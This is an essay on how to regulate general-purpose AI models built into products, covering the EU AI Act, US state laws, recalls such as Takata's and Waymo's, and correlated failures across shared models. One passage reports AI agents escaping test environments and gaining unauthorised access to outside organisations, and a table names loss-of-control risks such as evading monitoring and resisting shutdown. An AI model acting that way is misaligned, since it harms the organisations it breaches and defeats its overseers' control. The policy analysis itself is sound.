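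Freezing the version is the easiest condition to meet, at least with downloaded weights. A rented model stays the same only as long as the developer keeps that version available. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) suggests recertifying such models over their lifetime. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a less laborious method based on contracts like those for the wheel loader, in which replacing a model would require rechecking only the contracts that depend on it. That could work for response time but seems less promising for behaviour, since retraining can alter many behaviours at once and the integrator may not know which contracts are affected.

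The operating limits are the biggest obstacle. An engine maker can plot thrust against altitude and temperature, but nobody has a similar chart for all the requests people might send to a language model. The model might start dropping conditions once it is given 12 medical rules in one product and 40 hiring rules in another. Even a small learned component needs a lot of safety evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a component that recognises pedestrians so that a simulated car can brake. The researchers deliberately chose very narrow operating conditions, but the method they followed still required 34 pieces of safety evidence. They also tested the braking system as a whole, because tests of the model alone miss many safety violations.

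A part can be general-purpose and still be certified. Microcontrollers can run almost any program, yet suppliers sell them as safety elements out of context. This is possible because a manual defines what the chip must do for each instruction, so a tester can check it without knowing what the program is for. General-purpose language models are difficult to certify because they are general and also lack a complete specification, since no manual defines the right output for each input.

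A certificate for the whole model would imply too much, but certifying a few measured properties of a fixed version, such as its speed and how reliably it follows lists of a given length, seems feasible. Product makers could then stop repeating one another's work and compare their own results with a common figure, though the certificate would not show that any product is safe.

### The Takata airbag inflators

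The largest vehicle recall in US history was over a supplied part, the airbag inflator made by the Japanese company Takata. An inflator burns a propellant to fill the airbag with gas within milliseconds. Many of Takata's inflators used ammonium nitrate without a drying agent. Years of moisture and changing temperatures degraded the propellant, so in a crash it could burn too fast and burst the metal housing, throwing fragments at the people in the car.

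A Takata airbag inflator burst in a Honda Accord in Alabama in 2004, and both companies treated it as an isolated event. Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars, because the companies blamed a manufacturing error in particular batches. An inflator killed a teenager in Oklahoma in May 2009, and Honda widened its recall several times over the next two years. Other large car makers joined only in April 2013, when Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Mazda recalled about 3.4 million vehicles worldwide. In May 2015, eleven years after the Alabama accident, Takata declared its inflators defective in almost 34 million US vehicles, under pressure from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

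The US recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 makers. Each maker had to trace and repair its own cars, but there were too few replacement parts. In late 2015 NHTSA took over coordination and gave priority to older cars and to hot, humid regions, where the risk was highest. Some owners received a new inflator of the same design and later needed another replacement. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured at least 400.

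The case shows a serious weakness in checking whole products. US car makers certify their own vehicles and crash-test new cars, in which the inflator's propellant has not had time to degrade. After sale, most makers saw few or no ruptures, and the pattern became clear only when someone combined reports from several makers. In 2004, an authority that tracked the inflator as a part could have questioned every car maker that bought it.

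Approving the inflator separately might not have prevented the defect, however. The inflator had a fixed function, a measurable specification and a settled design, but the assumption about its operating limits was wrong, and nobody had shown that it would survive ten summers in Florida. Takata also gave car makers false test data, for which it pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017. A certificate based on Takata's own reports would have repeated their errors. Whole-product rules did help with the repairs, since car makers had records of their vehicles and dealers who could do the work.

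Unlike the fault in Takata's inflators, a fault in an AI model would be present in every copy from the first day, so an early test could find it. A software update can also reach products far faster than a mechanic can. But a product maker may not know which original model its own model descends from, whereas car makers knew they had bought Takata inflators.

### AI in medical devices and aircraft

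The FDA has applied its device-by-device approach to generative AI. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A developer therefore needs no FDA clearance to sell a model for general use, but a company that builds the model into a diagnostic product may need clearance for that product.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI at its first meeting, in November 2024. In its briefing paper, the agency raised the concern that a device maker may know little about a model it gets from another company. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The committee discussed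 generative AI again in November 2025, this time in mental-health devices. None of these steps created a way to approve a general-purpose model on its own, so the guidance on off-the-shelf software still describes the basic arrangement.

Aviation is in Section B of the AI Act's product list, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to draft the corresponding requirements in a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later apply across aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit this general framework into the rules for each field of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

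EASA is also extending the technical guidance that goes with its rules. An earlier edition dealt with AI that assists people or works alongside them. The third edition, which EASA (2026) still called "proposed" in a September conference paper, adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. EASA names reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules) among the techniques the guidance now covers.

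EASA reports that the Lufthansa Group presented its work on a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model at an EASA event. If a mechanic checks each suggestion against the approved manual, a step the assistant leaves out may only waste time. Aircraft engines have their own certificates, but the model behind such an assistant can't yet be certified the same way, because an engine certificate depends on tested limits that nobody has established for a language model.

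### The Waymo recalls

Regulators can act on AI at the level of the whole product, as they do with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Under US law, manufacturers don't need NHTSA's approval before selling a car, but they must report and remedy any safety defect they find. Waymo reports what the vehicle did on the road and recalls the complete automated driving system. NHTSA does not need to know which neural network inside the system made the mistake.

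In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because vehicles that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to its report to NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the update. The problem continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, says it is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo said the work was complete (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

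A May 2026 recall followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles restricted when and where they could drive without changing how the driving software responded to deep water. Similarly, a product maker that cannot repair a model can stop using it for the tasks at which it fails.

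Construction zones proved harder. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed how the software recognises construction zones and ranks them against other hazards. It had updated all 3,871 vehicles by 29 June, eleven weeks after the first incident listed.

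The repair was fast, but incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, though no collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway trips across the country and issued another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. It had no final remedy at the end of November. A second recall filed on the same day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall before filing it.

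Whole-product enforcement worked quickly here partly because Waymo develops the driving system and owns all the affected cars. It sees every incident and can update the fleet without contacting other owners. NHTSA's recall form has spaces for a component's supplier and for other manufacturers that bought the defective equipment, and Waymo had no company to enter in either. If ten car makers had used the same software in equal numbers of cars, each would have seen about one of the eleven incidents in October and November and might have treated it as an isolated event, as Honda and Takata did in 2004.

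## How rules on the model and its developer work

Under the model approach, a regulator can question the one company that supplies a model instead of waiting for that company's customers to discover that their products share a fault. Chapter V of the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on model suppliers since August 2025. California has imposed some since January 2026, and New York's begin in January 2027.

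### What every model developer owes in the EU

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, which is hard to measure. The computation used in training is easier to measure because a developer can count the additions and multiplications, known as floating point operations. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is a guide and not binding law. A model above it that can only transcribe speech would still be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

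Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

That is a small model by current standards, and a machinery maker could run it on a computer beside the robot, but it is still seven times over the threshold.

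A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has four duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. It must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities. It must tell companies that want to build the model into their systems what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A company that modifies somebody else's model heavily enough can take on these duties too.

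None of the four sets a performance standard. A developer that found its model failed to follow one instruction in twenty would have to document the result but could still supply the model.

Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. If the machinery maker downloads a small open model, the developer does not have to tell it about the model's limits. The machinery may therefore contain the model whose developer has the fewest duties, even though it is the only one of the three example products that can directly injure a worker.

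### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros in December 2024. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

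Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, and it must protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. No authority has to approve the model before release.

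### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office spent the first year helping developers comply, because the Commission had no power to enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information. Article 92 also lets it test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

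These powers cover systemic risks more clearly than ordinary reliability faults. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can order a recall without meeting that condition, as long as the measure is "necessary and appropriate". If the Commission tried to recall a model because it stops following a hospital's rules, the developer would answer that it had broken no duty, since none covers ordinary reliability. The wording of the recall power favours the Commission, but a court might well read it as only a means of enforcing the duties in the rest of the chapter.

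So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the questions concerned how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

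Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the AI Office its first hard case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to say this in connection with specific incidents. In November the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

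Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover testing. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. The Commission's position is therefore fairly strong if the model was already on the market when it escaped, and much weaker if it had not yet been released.

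### What the Code of Practice has developers test for

Article 55 does not specify which risks to test for. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025. Developers may sign the code or show that they comply with Article 55 in another way. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, not to makers of AI systems.

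Before a major decision, such as a release or a large training run, the developer works through a fixed sequence, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) sets out. It starts with a list of the systemic risks that the model might pose. It then estimates how likely and how severe each one is and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again, until every risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the risks that developers must always include:

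| Risk | What a test tries to find out |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Whether the model helps people without expertise make or use such weapons |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software well enough for large attacks |
| Loss of control | Whether the model evades monitoring or resists correction and shutdown |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model can change the beliefs or behaviour of large groups through deception or personal targeting |

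Any of these could hurt thousands of people at once. A rule on the model also suits these risks because a company that buys a model to sort job applications has neither the expertise nor any reason to test whether it can help build a weapon. Regulators learn a good deal about products from complaints and accidents, so product law is a poor way to prevent a harm that must not happen even once.

### Would anyone test for a triage error or a biased ranking?

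Under the Code, developers should also look beyond those four risks for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act defines a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. A triage error affects health and a biased ranking affects fundamental rights, but that is not enough on its own to make either a systemic risk.

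A model's tendency to drop one condition from a long list could meet the second and third requirements for a systemic risk if enough products contain the model. The first requirement, that the risk come from the model's capabilities, is harder to meet, because forgetting an instruction is a weakness and older, less capable models do it more often. Arguably, the danger does come from the model's capabilities, since hospitals trust it with triage only because it is so capable otherwise. That argument describes fairly how the harm arises, but a developer could reasonably reject it because it would make almost every defect in an advanced model a systemic risk.

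The case for treating a biased ranking as a systemic risk is somewhat stronger. If a thousand employers use one model that ranks older applicants slightly lower, the same people lose out again and again. The Code lists discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the model tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk, so a developer has to consider them as causes. But the developer does not have to test how its model ranks nurses in Poland or patients in an emergency department.

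Developers already measure how well their models follow instructions, because customers want to know. The dropped condition may therefore appear in a developer's figures, perhaps as a 2% failure rate on a standard test. No rule in the chapter sets an acceptable failure rate, and a rule on the model could not easily set one, because 2% may be tolerable in an office assistant but far too high in a triage assistant.

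### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate only the most advanced models and place the most extensive duties on large companies. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely.

| | EU AI Act, Chapter V | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Above 10^23 for documentation, above 10^25 for systemic risk | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
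| Company size | No minimum | Fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Documentation; for systemic risk, also testing, mitigation, incident reports and security | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
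| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The American laws rely mainly on disclosure. A developer in California writes and publishes its own safety framework and has to follow it, but the state does not prescribe the tests or a passing grade. This makes the law cheap to comply with and unlikely to become outdated, since the framework can change with the technology. However, a developer can also comply by following a weak framework.

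SB 53 has even less to do with everyday product faults than the EU's Code does. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a triage assistant contributed to sixty deaths in sixty hospitals over a year, those deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law.

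The federal government has tried to displace state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself override a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In November 2026 federal laws on frontier developers were still only proposals.

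### What a threshold based on training computation misses

Training computation has real advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can plan for the duties. The figure rises with cost, which keeps small companies out, and models trained with more computation have generally been able to do more. The estimate from parameters and tokens shows which models the thresholds include:

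| Parameters (15 trillion training tokens) | Operations | Duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | EU documentation |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | EU documentation |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | EU documentation and systemic-risk duties |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | EU systemic-risk duties and, for large companies, the full American duties |

Many product makers would choose one of the two smaller models, which are cheaper to run and answer faster. A model with 70 billion parameters could be inside thousands of products while its developer has no duty to test it for safety. The computation used in training indicates how much a model can do, but the damage from a shared fault depends on how many products contain the model and what those products do. A threshold based on how many other models are built from a model would cover different models than one based on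 computation.

The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the data, the computation and the model's reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European Commission accepts that a model can pose systemic risk because of its market impact even if it is not among the most capable. But companies that download weights do not have to register, so the count works best for rented models. Designation would also leave the content of the duties unchanged, so the developer would test whether the model helps with weapons but might never test it with a list of forty hospital rules.

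### The argument for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending, rather than the properties of any model, to decide whether the law applies. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They limit the proposal to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and leave specialised software to other laws.

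Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a spending threshold would cover frontier developers and spare start-ups, because only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The weakness is that methods spread to companies with smaller budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves write that nearly all of OpenAI's competitors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, soon copied its reasoning models. A mid-sized developer whose free models are in thousands of products might never reach a threshold of $1 billion a year.

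They then argue that computation is a poor sign of danger, and their main example is reasoning models here too. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released that same month, was better than many frontier models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly took less computation than that to train. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the computation used to generate artificial training text, and any learning after release. The EU and California have since settled part of this by counting later stages of training. They have not solved the problem that a model given longer to think becomes more capable, since that computation comes after training. Spending needs accounting rules too, but the argument holds up well on this point because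 a company's budget changes more slowly than its training methods.

A law could instead apply to models that show a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this because developers could then avoid regulation by not looking for the property. Their objection seems right, and it applies equally to any rule that makes a developer's duties depend on discovering unreliable behaviour.

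They think regulating uses comes too late for the worst risks. If training makes a model deceptive, its users can hardly detect the deception. They also think rules on uses are burdensome, and cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on access to a job. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. This example shows that the bill defined a decision too broadly, but it doesn't justify exempting a company that sells a tool to rank applicants from such duties, because the harm arises in the ranking and the company can test for it.

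The most persuasive argument for regulating the developer's conduct is that some dangers are not properties of any one model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a monitoring system. A developer might combine a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons with a weaker model that has it. The incidents of summer 2026 support this argument, since the agents broke into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests. A law on the developer's conduct would cover those tests whether or not the model was on the market.

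EU rules already include some duties of this kind. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the Code's eighth commitment, which requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The developer must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. These duties still apply because of a model, but they concern how the company is run. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that such mixtures are possible. SB 53 is also a mixture, since it sets thresholds for both computation and revenue.

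Finally, they compare developers with banks. American law approves drugs one at a time because a pill does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory, but it supervises banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. The comparison with banks works for a rented model because the developer runs it and can change it every day. A robot controller with downloaded weights is more like a pill, because once the machinery maker has its copy, better procedures at the developer do not protect the person working beside the robot.

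### Approval before release

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposed that regulators oversee general-purpose models much as the FDA oversees drugs and high-risk medical devices. The developer would have to prove that its model was safe enough, a regulator could block the model at set points before release, and scrutiny would continue afterwards. Lawmakers in the EU and California chose self-assessment and disclosure instead.

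Approval would place the burden of proof on the company that knows the model best, and one review could serve every product built on it. The FDA approves a drug for a named condition, so researchers can compare patients with that condition who receive the drug with those who don't. But a general-purpose model has no named condition, so the regulator would have to choose the tests. It would have caught the dropped instruction only if its tests had included long lists of rules.

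Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more limited form of control in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Intervening during training makes sense if a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the summer's incidents suggest. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that suit it. Compulsory testing burdens small competitors more, although a high threshold would exempt most of them.

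The EU is considering similar methods, but without a power of approval. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the office also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

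### Leicht's case against product policy

All these proposals leave room for product law. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, argues that governments should rely on it much less and regulate what goes into AI, such as developers, computing power and data, partly because the same abilities produce both benefits and harms. A model that explains chemistry well to children may also explain it well to criminals, and a regulator responsible for one type of harm has little reason to consider the benefits elsewhere. Leicht also argues that autonomous agents weaken the link between what a maker intends and what happens, and that some harms build up across many products. Smartphones, for example, may have damaged teenagers' mental health even though no single phone or app did.

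The point about accumulated harm is the most relevant to a fault shared by many products, but the two problems differ because a dropped instruction causes a visible error in each product, and the hard part is connecting the reports. The argument about benefits is weaker for the triage assistant, since medical-device law already weighs a device's benefits against its risks. Leicht accepts that product comparisons work where a new technology resembles an old one, as with self-driving cars and human drivers. A triage assistant does a job that nurses already do, so a regulator can compare its error rate with theirs.

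Leicht acknowledges that moving away from product rules would allow some preventable harm in the near future. Much of that harm would fall on people who never chose to use the model, such as a patient in a waiting room or a worker beside a robot.

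## How one model's faults reach many products

When a triage assistant overlooks a sick infant, the fault may have started with the model's developer, the company that built the assistant, or the hospital. Where it started affects how many other products share it and who can correct it.

### Four places where a failure can start

The triage assistant, the robot controller and the hiring tool all contain the same general-purpose model, but most of their possible failures are unrelated.

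| Where the failure starts | Example | Where else it can appear | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the shared model | The model drops one condition from a long list, so the triage assistant ignores the rule about infants | In the other two products, and in any product that gives the model long lists | The model developer; product makers can only work around it |
| In the product maker's changes | The medical company fine-tunes the model on records of adult patients, and the assistant then underrates fever in babies | Nowhere, unless the company passes on the tuned model | The medical company |
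| In the fit between model and setting | A controller that worked in a bright workshop goes into a cold store and misses workers in thick white clothing | In similar products in similar places | The robot maker, or the factory that chose the setting |
| In the interaction of several systems | A job board's software cuts each CV to one page, and the hiring tool treats the missing years as unemployment | Wherever the two systems meet | Either company, once they compare what one sends and the other expects |

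If the triage assistant overlooks infants, the original model may have dropped the rule about infants, or the fine-tuning may have made the model less likely to follow it. The medical company can check by running the same cases through the original model. If the original follows the rule, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. Some failures come from both the model and the product's design. A model might follow five rules perfectly but drop one out of forty, so the product's maker could avoid the failure by shortening the list.

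Tests of the finished product suit failures that come from the maker's changes or from the setting, because the maker knows both.

### Common-cause failure

In engineering, a common-cause failure is one in which several parts fail together for the same reason. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* sets four criteria for it. At least two components must fail, or be in a state in which they would fail when needed. The failures must be close enough in time to make it uncertain whether the components can do their job. They must have a single shared cause and a "coupling mechanism", which exposes several components to that cause. They must also occur within the components themselves. Weights shared by several AI products are a coupling mechanism because they expose each product to the same model's faults.

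Nuclear engineers take common-cause failures seriously because they defeat backup systems. A second pump is little help if the same faulty part stops both. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes these failures as important contributors to risk in nuclear plants. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to software in digital control systems, where two copies of a program can make the same error on the same input.

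Suppose that 100 products each have a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that their makers' tests missed. The expected number of faulty products is 100 × 0.01 = 1, whether or not they share a model. But the variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, is very different:

Independent faults: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99

One shared fault: 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99

| Source of each product's 1% risk | Expected faulty products | Variance | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
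|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each product separately | 1 | 0.99 | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
| One tenth from the shared model | 1 | 10.7 | 60% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Entirely from the shared model | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1 in 100, and then all 100 fail |

Even if only a tenth of each product's risk comes from the shared model, ten or more failures are about 13,000 times as likely as they would be if the faults were independent.

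A fully shared model also looks safer most of the time. At least one product is faulty in 63% of cases if faults are independent, but in only 1% if any fault would affect every product. A few years without problems are therefore weak evidence that a widely used model is safe.

In all three situations, each of the 100 certificates can correctly list a 1% chance of failure, which adds up to one expected failure. The certificates don't record the chance that the products fail together, because that is not a property of any single product. To calculate it, an authority would need to know which products contain the same model and how much of their risk comes from it.

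### Algorithmic monoculture in hiring

Researchers who study shared decision software call the problem algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting many fields with the same crop, which one disease can then destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can rely on its own judgement or on a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can be right to choose the algorithm and still hire worse people overall than if neither had used it.

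An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. There are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. Each firm, using its own judgement, ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%.

If the firms judge separately, the one that chooses first hires the strong candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm has a 65% chance of picking that candidate from the two who remain, because it either ranked the strong candidate first (50%) or ranked only the person already hired higher (half of 30%). Together they find the strong candidate 50% + 50% × 0.65 = 82.5% of the time. If both use the algorithm, they hire its top two, which include the strong candidate only 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. But if either firm alone went back to its own judgement, its chance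 of hiring the strong candidate would fall from 40% to 38%.

The loss here is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theory depends on firms competing for the same people, so it offers little evidence about robots or triage.

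A different concern for applicants is that every employer may reject the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If three systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share failed by all three is 0.1%. If the actual share is 1%, the ratio is 10.

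The researchers first trained models on credit and census records, using either the same people's records for each task or separate samples. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio but barely changed error rates, so an accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

Building on a shared general-purpose model did not always make failures more uniform. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared one. In tests on text, failures were most uniform when the researchers left the shared model untouched and trained only a small classifier on top. But a method that kept 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced failures about as uniform as those from full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The number of weights the triage assistant shares with the original model is therefore a poor guide to how many of that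 model's faults remain.

The main follow-up, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), used real decisions on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. The vendor's software judges applicants by how they play online games, so it is not a language model. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 US firms, the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

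Some of the difference may come from the applicants' data, because pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. The researchers also tested 939 applicants on 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52, so nobody was rejected for every job. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 suitable positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

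The same data also show that an audit of the vendor's combined results would have missed a problem that an audit of each job could find. Across all positions, the software recommended Black applicants about 90% as often as white applicants, which is above the 80% level that US guidelines use as a warning sign. But 10.6% of individual positions showed a statistically significant gap beyond that level.

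### Different models, same mistakes

Product makers could try to avoid a shared fault by choosing different models. This works only if the models fail independently, an assumption software engineers have doubted for decades. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, written separately at two universities from one specification. The versions were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

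Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. Using answers from two public collections of multiple-choice tests, they counted how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

| Test collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
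|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them. A product maker that switched from one to the other would have gained almost no diversity.

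Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms, each using a different model, interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, though some of them may have been poor matches for the job. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

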